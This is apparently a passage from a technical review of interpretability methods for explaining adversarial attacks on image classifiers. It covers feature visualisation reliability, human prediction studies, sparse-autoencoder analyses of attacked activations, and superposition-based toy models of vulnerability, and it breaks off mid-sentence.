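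Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that the link also runs in the other direction. Classifiers they trained to have aligned gradients became significantly more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness.

These results suggest that the noise in an unregularised visualisation reflects the standard network itself, since the same search produces legible images on a robust network. The illegible image may therefore be the more relevant one for explaining attacks. The robust network's legible image is not a valid substitute, because adversarial training produces different weights, and a unit in one network need not have a counterpart in the other.

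### Does a network process visualisations like photographs?

The most thorough criticism of the method comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisations without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal version approaches this from the other side and requires two units, $u$ and $v$, with the same visualisation but different behaviour:

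$$\exists\, u,v:\; m(u)=m(v)\;\text{ and }\; u \not\sim v.$$

Here $m$ is the method and $\sim$ means "behaves the same as". In both versions, the image fails to determine what the unit does.

Geirhos and colleagues first showed that standard visualisation is unreliable in this sense by modifying networks. They changed GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) so that visualising its last layer produced images of their choosing, while its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, a later classifier, they gave all 512 units of one layer nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy. The same manipulation worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. This is possible because visualisations differ so much from photographs that a network can respond to the two differently.

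These cases require tampering with a network, so they don't show that visualisations of ordinary networks mislead. To test whether they do, Geirhos and colleagues designed a sanity check for an unmodified GoogLeNet. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

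They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each, and recorded the activations throughout the network. At each layer they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units respond most strongly to both. They averaged this for pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), for pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and for visualisations paired with photographs of their own class ($r_{\text{vis}}$). The normalised similarity is

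$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}},$$

so a visualisation that the network processes just like another photograph of the class scores 1, and one that it processes like an unrelated photograph scores 0.

In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, $s$ stayed near 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This rise is weak evidence that the network processes visualisations like photographs, because the optimiser built each visualisation to activate a last-layer unit, so we would expect some similarity near the end. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

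Geirhos and colleagues repeated this check to test whether any unusual image would fail it, using baselines from two other collections of photographs: ImageNet-V2, on which standard models lose about 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class within these collections were far more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result, though visualisations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

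The check covers one network and ten classes, and passing it would not prove that a visualisation is right. If a unit responds to grass and every cow in the training data stands on grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass could pass and still suggest the wrong feature.

Attacked images are unnatural too, so a visualisation that misrepresents how the network processes photographs might still describe how it processes attacks. Geirhos and colleagues did not include attacked images in their comparisons, but their check would be easy to extend. A researcher could measure how each layer's activations change between the clean and the attacked dog, and compare this with the change between noise and an ostrich visualisation. Comparing changes rather than the activations themselves matters because the attacked image is still mostly a photograph of a dog, so its early activations should resemble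 those of the clean image whatever the attack does later. If the two changes were similar well before the last layers, that would be good evidence that visualisations can help explain attacks.

### What a maximum can tell us about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. In their theorems, a unit is a function $f$ that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation supplies the images that produce the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations. A decoder, which could be a person or a program, uses these to predict $f(x)$ for other images $x$.

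A decoder that ignores the images and always guesses halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. By the main theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any decoder, there is a unit with the same visualisation on which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range. This holds for neural networks in general, for piecewise linear functions, and for functions that only rise or only fall.

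A case with a single pixel shows why. Let $f_1$ stay at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5, then rise steadily to 1. Let $f_2$ rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay at 1. For both functions, a search for the pixel values that minimise and maximise activation can return 0 and 1. At 0.5, however, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The decoder can't even determine whether the activation is nearer the minimum or the maximum. The paper proves that prediction is reliable for constant functions and for straight lines in one dimension, but not for linear functions of two or more inputs.

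Unlike the sanity check, the theorems cover every input, including attacked ones. One possible exception is functions that can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing every pixel by at most $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. If $L$ is known and small enough, a decoder can do better. But if an attack with a budget of 8/255 moves a unit by half its range, $L$ must be at least $0.5/(8/255)$, or about 16. With a constant that large, the impossibility result applies whenever the most and least activating images differ by about 0.13 or more in some pixel value, which they almost always do. The exception is therefore little help for the units that attacks affect most.

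These are worst-case results, and feature visualisation may be more reliable for real units than the theorems suggest. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units that mislead a given decoder. They also report preliminary evidence that people find a unit easier to interpret if its gradient changes direction less at the start of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across GoogLeNet units.

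### Do visualisations help people predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were the visualisations of Olah and colleagues, compared with 50% for guessing. When the reference images were photographs that strongly activated the channel, they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

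The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations, which made the task as easy as possible. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task that comes closer to a causal question. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square covered in a different place, and had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. The study recruited 323 people online.

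Participants were right about 68% of the time with visualisations, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have given 63%. Visualisations helped only a little, and no more than photographs did. This casts some doubt on the claim by Olah and colleagues that optimisation separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause.

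Larger vision models have not proved easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models and found no model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Visualisations of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped participants significantly more than those of the standard version, which fits the clearer images such networks produce. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than visualisations.

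Newer visualisation methods do better in some studies. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports on MACO, which constrains how strongly each spatial frequency appears in the image. In an occlusion task with 174 participants and three networks, including a vision transformer, the type of visualisation significantly affected how often people chose correctly. *VITAL* (2025) steers the search towards images whose activations are distributed like those of real images. In its study of 42 people and 13 ResNet-50 units, the method helped people interpret the units better than earlier methods did. But making the images more natural may also make them less faithful to what an attack does, and this can't be detected from better human scores.

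All these studies asked people about photographs, sometimes with a part covered. If the perturbation is invisible, the clean and attacked versions of a dog photo look the same, and no reference image can help someone tell which one activates the feather unit more. Researchers could instead show people the perturbation itself, amplified until it is visible, and ask which of several units it activates. Good scores on that task would be evidence that visualisations can help explain attacked images.

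### Visualisation as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of the method can reply that nobody should treat a visualisation as proof. Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and described it as one building block among several. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network rather than for confirming a claim, and advise combining it with photographs that activate the unit. The fur unit is an example of this use, since the first image suggested a wrong hypothesis and further images and photographs corrected it.

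This defence is reasonable, though it supports a more modest role for the method than its strongest advocates have claimed. It also works less well for attacks than for photographs. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects fur can look through a dataset for counterexamples like the spoon. For an attack, the researcher would instead look at many perturbations that activate the unit, but these usually look like noise whether the hypothesis is right or wrong.

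*Feature Accentuation* (2024) is better suited to particular images because its method starts from a real image instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen feature there. The paper reports that the network processes the resulting images along a natural circuit, which would answer the main worry raised by the sanity check. If the method produced feathers on the attacked dog, they might have grown out of the perturbation, or they might be there only because the regulariser favours them. Running it on the clean dog with the same settings would help to separate the two, since feathers that appear equally in both images can't come from the attack.

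Even a convincing feature visualisation would not show whether a unit causes the model's error on an attacked image. Patching can test that, but it can't determine whether "feathers" is the right name for what the unit detects.

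## What do sparse autoencoders show when a model is attacked?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a list of every latent that is active on an image, so a researcher can compare the lists for the clean and attacked dog images without first picking a unit or direction, as feature visualisation requires. Gorton and Lewis counted the latents on such lists. Stevinson and colleagues ran the rest of the network on the SAE's reconstruction to see whether the attack still worked.

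### Counting active latents

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the outputs of successive stages of ResNet18, an image classifier. They reasoned that an attack that exploits interference must switch on many features, because each contributes only a little to the target, so attacked images should have a higher L0. Their averages, over 100,000 images per condition, were:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
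|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

These figures come from the corrected version of September 2025. A bug in the plotting code had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images in the paper's chart.

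L0 rose under both attacks at every layer, as Gorton and Lewis predicted, and the averages are very precise because there were so many images. But at layer 4, the last stage before the classifier, FGSM raised L0 by less than 2%, which fits the prediction less well. If most of those images fooled the network, it can fail with almost no extra active latents at that stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that iterative attacks are better at exploiting interference that builds up over the layers, and they note that PGD usually succeeds more often. Separate L0 averages for successful and failed FGSM images would help explain the small increase, but they report only the overall averages.

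They also don't state the attacks' budgets or which kind of SAE produced the counts. The SAE was presumably trained with an L1 penalty, because a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active whatever the input. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, restricted their own counts to L1-trained SAEs for this reason.

The most important omission is a random-noise control, so we can't tell how much of the rise in L0 any change of the same size would have caused. In the first layer, FGSM raised L0 more than PGD did, although PGD is the stronger attack. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed, whereas PGD can change many by less, so the early rise may depend more on the size of the change than on how much it harms the model's predictions.

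### What else raises L0?

L0 also rises when inputs are corrupted without an attack. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, cut photographs into patches, shuffled them, and ran the results through a CLIP vision transformer. More latents became active than on the intact photographs, especially in the middle layers, and the effect grew as the patches got smaller. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports a similar effect for text. When every word of a story contained a typo, a small language model trained on clean stories activated nearly 30% more latents in one middle layer.

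A higher L0 is therefore good evidence that the activations are unusual for the SAE, but interference is only one of many possible causes.

L0 also doesn't measure how strongly each latent is active, so it can rise when existing features merely become stronger. In the two-unit layer described earlier, feature B at strength 0.5 gives feature A a readout of 0.3. Suppose the SAE's encoder subtracts 0.4 from every readout and sets negative results to zero, so that only B's latent is active. If B doubles in strength, A's readout becomes 0.6, A's latent becomes active at 0.2, and L0 rises from 1 to 2. The two features' directions did interfere, but the false detection of A is an error in the SAE's description, and the network itself might not have used A's readout.

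This could matter for PGD because it usually keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which may leave unusually strong activations in the last layers. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) cites earlier findings that CLIP's embeddings, which summarize whole images, grow in length as noise increases. A simple control would be to rescale the attacked activations to the length of the clean ones before counting.

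If interference explains the higher count, the additional latents should have directions that overlap with the direction required for the attack, and restoring their clean values should undo much of the damage. Both results together with a layer 4 count of 351 would be much stronger evidence of interference than the count alone.

### Does the attack survive reconstruction?

Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise, in an appendix that they describe as preliminary. They studied a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer with publicly available SAEs, each of which has 49,152 latents for a 768-dimensional layer. They took 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.02. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. Classification accuracy was:

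| Input | Without SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Accuracy on attacked images starts at zero because the experiment includes only successful attacks. At layers 2, 5 and 8, reconstruction hardly affected accuracy on clean images, and the attack still worked on 98% or 99% of the images. This suggests that the reconstruction contains enough of the attack to cause the error. The result is not conclusive for the early layers, because a vision transformer keeps a separate vector, or token, for each image patch and a class token for the whole image. The appendix uses some SAEs trained on class tokens and others trained on patches. If a run replaced only the class token at layer 2, the attack would remain in the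 patch tokens and could still affect later layers.

At layer 11, SAE reconstruction restored the correct label on 11% of the attacked images. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the SAE may filter out some of the adversarial noise. But reconstruction at that layer also lowered accuracy by 14 points on clean images and 13 on noisy ones, so it disturbs the network considerably on any input. If an attack has barely succeeded, the correct class is probably still a close second, and an unrelated disturbance could make it the top prediction again. Measuring logit margins would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if the SAE's effect were compared with that of a random change of the same size.

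Plots in the same appendix show how many latents are active on clean, attacked and noisy images, and how much the sets of active latents overlap. The noisy images provide a control that Gorton and Lewis's counts lack, but Stevinson and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the plots and offer them as leads for future work.

### Testing which part of the activation carries the attack

An SAE learns to reproduce activations from natural images, and an attack can push activations outside that training distribution. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* reports that attacked images concentrate in a specific region of CLIP's embedding space. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), clean and attacked activations stayed close in the early layers, then gradually diverged starting in the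 middle layers. An SAE may therefore describe attacked images poorly even if it describes clean ones well, and its errors may be largest in the late layers, where Gorton and Lewis found the largest rise in L0.

A low reconstruction error on natural images does little to rule this out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a vision SAE that left only 1.3% of the activation variance unexplained. But a single direction accounted for 96% of the total variance, and the SAE left about 34% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. An attack could do a lot of damage within that 34%. The error is also partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in language models, a linear function of the activation can predict a large fraction of it.

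To find out where the attack is, one can split the clean activation $h_c$ and the attacked activation $h_a$ into a reconstruction and an error:

$$h_c = \hat h_c + e_c, \qquad h_a = \hat h_a + e_a.$$

A researcher then runs the attacked image twice more. In one run, the layer's activation becomes $\hat h_c + e_a$, which restores the latents but keeps the attacked error. In the other it becomes $\hat h_a + e_c$, which restores only the error. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the dog's margin is +6 on the clean image and −4 on the attacked one. If restoring the latents raises the margin to +4 and restoring the error raises it only to −2, the recovery fractions are 0.8 and 0.2, and most of the attack's effect passes through the latents. If the fractions are reversed, an explanation based on latents cannot account for most of the failure at this layer. The two fractions need not add up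 to 1, because the later layers are not linear.

Both runs also need the controls described earlier: random changes of matched length, and the reverse patches into the clean run.

The same approach works for the five feather latents. Let $F$ be that set, $z_j$ the activation of latent $j$, and $w_j$ its direction in the decoder. The edited activation is

$$h' = h_a + \sum_{j\in F}\big(z_j^{\,c}-z_j^{\,a}\big)\,w_j.$$

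This changes only what the chosen latents contribute, so it avoids the 14-point loss that full reconstruction caused on clean images. But a second SAE would divide the activation differently, so a finding that the attack lies in the reconstruction error depends partly on which SAE was used. It may mean only that the SAE's dictionary lacks a direction the network uses.

There is some evidence that attacks change sparse autoencoder latents. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses these latents to detect attacked images in vision-language models, and reports strong performance even on types of attack that its detector had not seen. But a latent can help detect an attack without contributing to the model's error.

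*At the Edge of Understanding* combines the latents and the error in one score for unusual inputs:

$$E(h) = \frac{\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the training data and $p_i$ is the fraction of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. A latent active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on one in a thousand adds almost seven times its activation strength. This measure is more informative than L0 because it distinguishes rare latents from common ones and strong activations from weak ones. For adversarial images it would be best to report the two terms separately, because a high total could come from either the latents or the error.

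### How latents get their names

Even if an attack works through five latents, researchers still have to show that those latents represent feathers. The usual method is to collect the images that activate a latent most, mark the patches where it is strongest, and look for what those patches have in common. This can mislead in a vision transformer because attention moves information between patches, so a latent may be active at one patch because of something in another.

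Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a latent they call "Despair". On one image it was most active at a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere drove the activation. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces the latent back through the SAE and the transformer to score each input patch by its contribution to the activation.

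Han and colleagues checked the scores with an insertion test. The test adds patches of the original image to a blank one in order of importance and measures how quickly the latent's activation recovers. In a CLIP transformer, CaFE's order recovered the activation much faster than an order based on where the latent was most active. The advantage was modest for latents whose activation and cause were in the same place. Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 latents at each layer by eye. Mismatches between the two locations were rare before layer 9 and affected about 14% of latents at layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

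A mostly blank image is unnatural too, so the test may not reflect how the latent behaves on whole photographs. A better version for attacks would start from the clean image of the dog and add the perturbation one patch at a time. This would show which parts of the perturbation activate the feather latent, but not whether "feathers" is the right name for it.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the names given to latents. Its method, RecSAEI, turns one latent up or down in the patches where it is most active. Like the edit described above, it leaves the SAE's error in place. A separately trained decoder then converts the altered activations back into an image so people can see what changed. The images that most activated one latent all showed birds with pale tails, but the latent could also have been responding to pose or flight. Turning it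 up made the tail whiter, which favoured the colour explanation.

To measure whether such pictures help, they chose 1,000 latents for each combination of dataset and image encoder. For each latent they found five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but activated it very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, saw the evidence about the latent and guessed which photograph activated it more. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives its accuracy in percent for two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, by the evidence it saw:

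| Dataset and encoder | Text description | Top images | Top images and interventions | Top and bottom images | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB (birds), DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB (birds), SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
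| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Bottom images, which barely activate the latent, helped more than interventions did in every row. When the evaluator already had both top and bottom images, adding interventions raised accuracy by another 1.1 to 1.8 points on the bird and car datasets. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 0.4 points for SigLIP 2 and lowered it by 0.7 for DINOv3. When the evaluator had only top images, adding interventions lowered accuracy on ImageNet with DINOv3 by 3.3 points. With 5,000 pairs, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance, but a difference of 3.3 is harder to attribute to chance.

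Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broad categories make the task easier without interventions. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss. The SAE may be partly responsible for the loss, since its reconstruction error on DINOv3 was larger for ImageNet than for the other datasets. The loss matters here because much research on adversarial examples uses ImageNet classifiers.

The interventions were also imprecise. When the researchers altered a patch latent, decoded the result into an image and encoded that image again, the latent had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. Latents of the class token, which they altered indirectly through groups of patch latents, moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

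The decoder tends to produce natural-looking images, so if an attack adds an invisible pattern that activates the latent, the decoder could turn it into visible feathers. Learned priors can have the same effect in feature visualisation. The benchmark also excluded latents that were active on many images or mostly on backgrounds, and an attack may well use some of these.

Neither the insertion test nor this benchmark measures whether a latent affects the classifier's output. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) tested this on a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish ten classes. Flovik named latents using feature visualisation and maps of the image regions that activated them, then edited the classifier's final weights to suppress individual latents. Suppressing the "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Churches and petrol pumps both activated a "tower"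 latent, but suppressing it mainly harmed recognition of petrol pumps, a difference that the latent's top images alone would not have revealed. The network may have other ways to recognise a church.

### Do SAEs with different seeds find the same latents?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations of a language model, Llama 3 8B, and changed only the random seed. With 131,000 latents per SAE, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1-trained SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a full list of the features the model uses.

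Vision SAEs have a similar problem. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) matched the latents of TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. As a first approximation, the paper takes this to mean that half the concepts recur and half are new, but it could also mean that nearly every latent has a loose counterpart. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared its own vision SAEs across three seeds and found that 28.8% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. The median best match was 0.395, so a typical latent had only a weak counterpart.

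*Archetypal SAE* proposes a constraint on the dictionary that makes the latents agree much better across seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) objects that both runs in that comparison started from the same dictionary, so their final agreement does not show that training brought them together. This objection seems right, though it leaves open whether the constraint helps when the starting dictionaries differ. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability across seeds to the encoder and decoder learning separately, and reports that training them to align significantly improves agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

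Others reply that the disagreement matters less than it appears to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and tended to respond to rare surface details. But they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across runs and that each SAE divided up differently, so they weren't just noise. *At the Edge of Understanding* defends its counts with a similar point, since they don't require any particular latent to be the correct one.

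This reply works well for explaining how a network processes ordinary inputs, but it is weaker for attacks. An unstable latent may matter little on average because it is rarely active, but an attacker can search for inputs that activate it strongly. Researchers therefore need to measure its effect on attacked images separately.

The subspace argument also doesn't justify the name "feather latent", since another SAE may divide the same subspace differently. At most, it supports the claim that the attack moves the activation within that subspace, and this claim holds only if the recovery fraction is similar with every SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) begins to test this kind of consistency in vision models by carrying ablations from one SAE to another and comparing the results with those from SAEs whose decoder directions are random.

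### Random weights and random images

A latent's top images can look coherent even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this failure for metrics that test whether an automatically written description of an SAE latent in a language model predicts when the latent will be active. Random layers still tend to give similar inputs similar activations, which makes the result less surprising. In an untrained vision model, a latent could respond to many feathery photographs simply because their pixels have similar statistics.

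*From Noise to Narrative* passed 1.3 million images of random noise through a trained CLIP model and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. For many latents, the 16 ImageNet photographs that activated the latent most had closely related labels, although the SAEs had never been trained on activations from photographs. Some latents also passed a causal test, in which adding the latent's direction had to change the predicted label of all 32 unrelated images to the latent's concept. SAEs trained with different seeds and settings shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and about 25% in deeper layers.

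Even if a network did learn a feather direction, inputs with no visible feathers may activate it. An invisible perturbation could also activate it, and the latent's name would then describe how the network represented the image, not what the attacker added to it.

Defenders of SAEs can answer the random-network result with causal tests. A network with random weights can't classify dogs, so it has no correct behaviour for an attack to disrupt or a patch to restore. If restoring five latents in a trained classifier raises the dog's margin from −4 to +3 and matched random changes do not, those latents affect the classification even if their names are wrong.

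### Latents that change while the answer stays the same

A small input change can also alter the latents without affecting the network's output. Later layers may ignore some of the directions the SAE uses, and a latent near its threshold can switch on or off after a tiny shift. An attacker could target the latents directly by following the gradient of a latent's activation instead of the loss.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies this weakness in language models. It defines an SAE as robust to the extent that its latents still correspond to the concepts in the input after small adversarial edits. The definition assumes that a small edit changes the input's meaning only slightly. This can fail for text, where adding "not" may reverse a sentence's meaning, but it suits adversarial images well because a valid perturbation, by definition,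 leaves the correct label unchanged.

If the feather latents activate on the attacked image of a dog, the network may represent feathers there, or the SAE may have wrongly decomposed an unfamiliar activation that later layers process differently. Researchers can test this by searching for perturbations of the same size that activate the latents equally strongly but leave the dog correctly classified. If such perturbations are easy to find, the latents' activity can't by itself explain the "ostrich" classification.

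## How could superposition make a network vulnerable?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are only estimates of a network's features, so researchers can't use them to settle whether an attack works through interference. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers choose the features and can calculate the interference from the weights.

### How small changes add up

Because a feature's readout includes interference from the others, an attacker who changes the strength of each feature $i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$ changes the readout of a target feature $t$ by

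$$\Delta r_t = \delta_t + \sum_{i\neq t}\delta_i\,(v_t^\top v_i).$$

On ordinary inputs, most features are absent and the contributions of the rest partly cancel. But an attacker can give each $\delta_i$ the same sign as feature $i$'s overlap with the target, $v_t^\top v_i$, so that every term raises the readout.

Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with the target, and no feature may change by more than 0.05. Changing the target directly raises its readout by only 0.05. Changing the other 100 as well, each in the direction that raises the target's readout, adds $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, for a total of 0.55. Gorton and Lewis point out that coordinated changes like these can overwhelm the negative biases that networks use to suppress small false readouts. The false readouts then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit interference again.

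An L2 budget helps the attacker less, because many small changes use it up. The best choice makes each $\delta_i$ proportional to the overlap, and the readout then rises by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\textstyle\sum_{i\neq t}(v_t^\top v_i)^2}.$$

For the same 100 features this is $1.41\,\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon$ for a direct change. If $k$ features of length 1 are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the expression under the root equals $k/d$, the number of features per dimension. Some link between vulnerability and features per dimension therefore follows from the algebra alone.

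### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues extended this reasoning to classification. In their toy task, each of $k$ classes has one or more input numbers that count as evidence for it, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. An encoder compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and a decoder computes the logits, $z = W_d h$. Row $c$ of the decoder, $w_c^\top$, is the class vector used to compute the logit for class $c$. When $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class vectors are in superposition. The task is useful because a program can recompute the totals after an attack and check whether the correct answer has changed.

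Their Proposition 1 gives the L2 perturbation that most reduces the logit margin between the correct class $s$ and the attack's class $t$. The margin is $(w_s-w_t)^\top W_e x$, so a perturbation $\delta$ lowers it by $g^\top\delta$, where

$$g = W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_2\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\|g\|_2$. Both become equalities when $\delta$ points along $g$ and uses the whole budget. The best perturbation is therefore

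$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)}{\|W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)\|_2},$$

and it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. With more than two classes, a third one may overtake both, so the proposition doesn't guarantee that the network outputs $t$.

In the trained networks, the encoder directions for class $c$ were close to the class vector $w_c$. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class $c$ roughly in proportion to $w_c^\top w_t - w_c^\top w_s$. This difference is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$ if the class vectors are orthogonal, but if they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for classes not involved in the error.

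The proposition does not depend on superposition, because $g$ is the gradient of $z_t - z_s$, and following that gradient is the best L2 attack on any linear network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

### Three classes in a plane

An example from the same work shows what the arrangement of the class vectors adds. Networks A and B both represent three classes in two dimensions, with $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, and use the same directions for encoding and decoding. In network A, $v_3 = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. In network B, $v_3 = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the weight on class 3's input is

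$$\text{A: } v_3^\top(v_2-v_1) = 0, \qquad \text{B: } v_3^\top(v_2-v_1) = -\sqrt2.$$

The full attack directions are $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, -\sqrt2)$. Their lengths are 1.41 and 2, so the same budget can lower the margin 41% further in network B. Both networks have rank 2, since their hidden layers use two independent dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that explanations based on rank alone cannot account for the difference between the attacks.

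For example, suppose both networks receive the input $(0, 0.5, 0)$, which contains evidence only for class 2, and we then raise class 3's value to 0.4. Class 2 still has the most evidence. In network B, the hidden vector becomes $(0.28, 0.22)$ and the logits become 0.28, 0.22 and 0.05, so the network outputs class 1, for which the input contains no evidence. Network A still outputs class 2, but it is vulnerable to a different change. If we raise class 1's value to 0.25 instead, network A outputs class 3.

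A third arrangement has superposition and no such weakness. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has an inner product of −0.5. Each logit is then

$$z_c = 1.5\,x_c - 0.5\,(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

The subtracted part is the same for all classes, so the interference cancels when the logits are compared. The largest logit therefore always belongs to the class with the most evidence, and the network classifies every input correctly, attacked or not.

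This escape works only when the network is just one dimension short. To classify every input correctly, a linear network must place the boundary between each pair of classes exactly where their totals are equal, which takes at least $k-1$ dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it must misclassify some inputs. How close these are to inputs the network will actually receive depends on the arrangement.

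### Vulnerability and features per dimension

The first experiments used networks that reconstruct their input instead of classifying it. Elhage and colleagues compressed sparse features with a matrix $W$ and recovered them with

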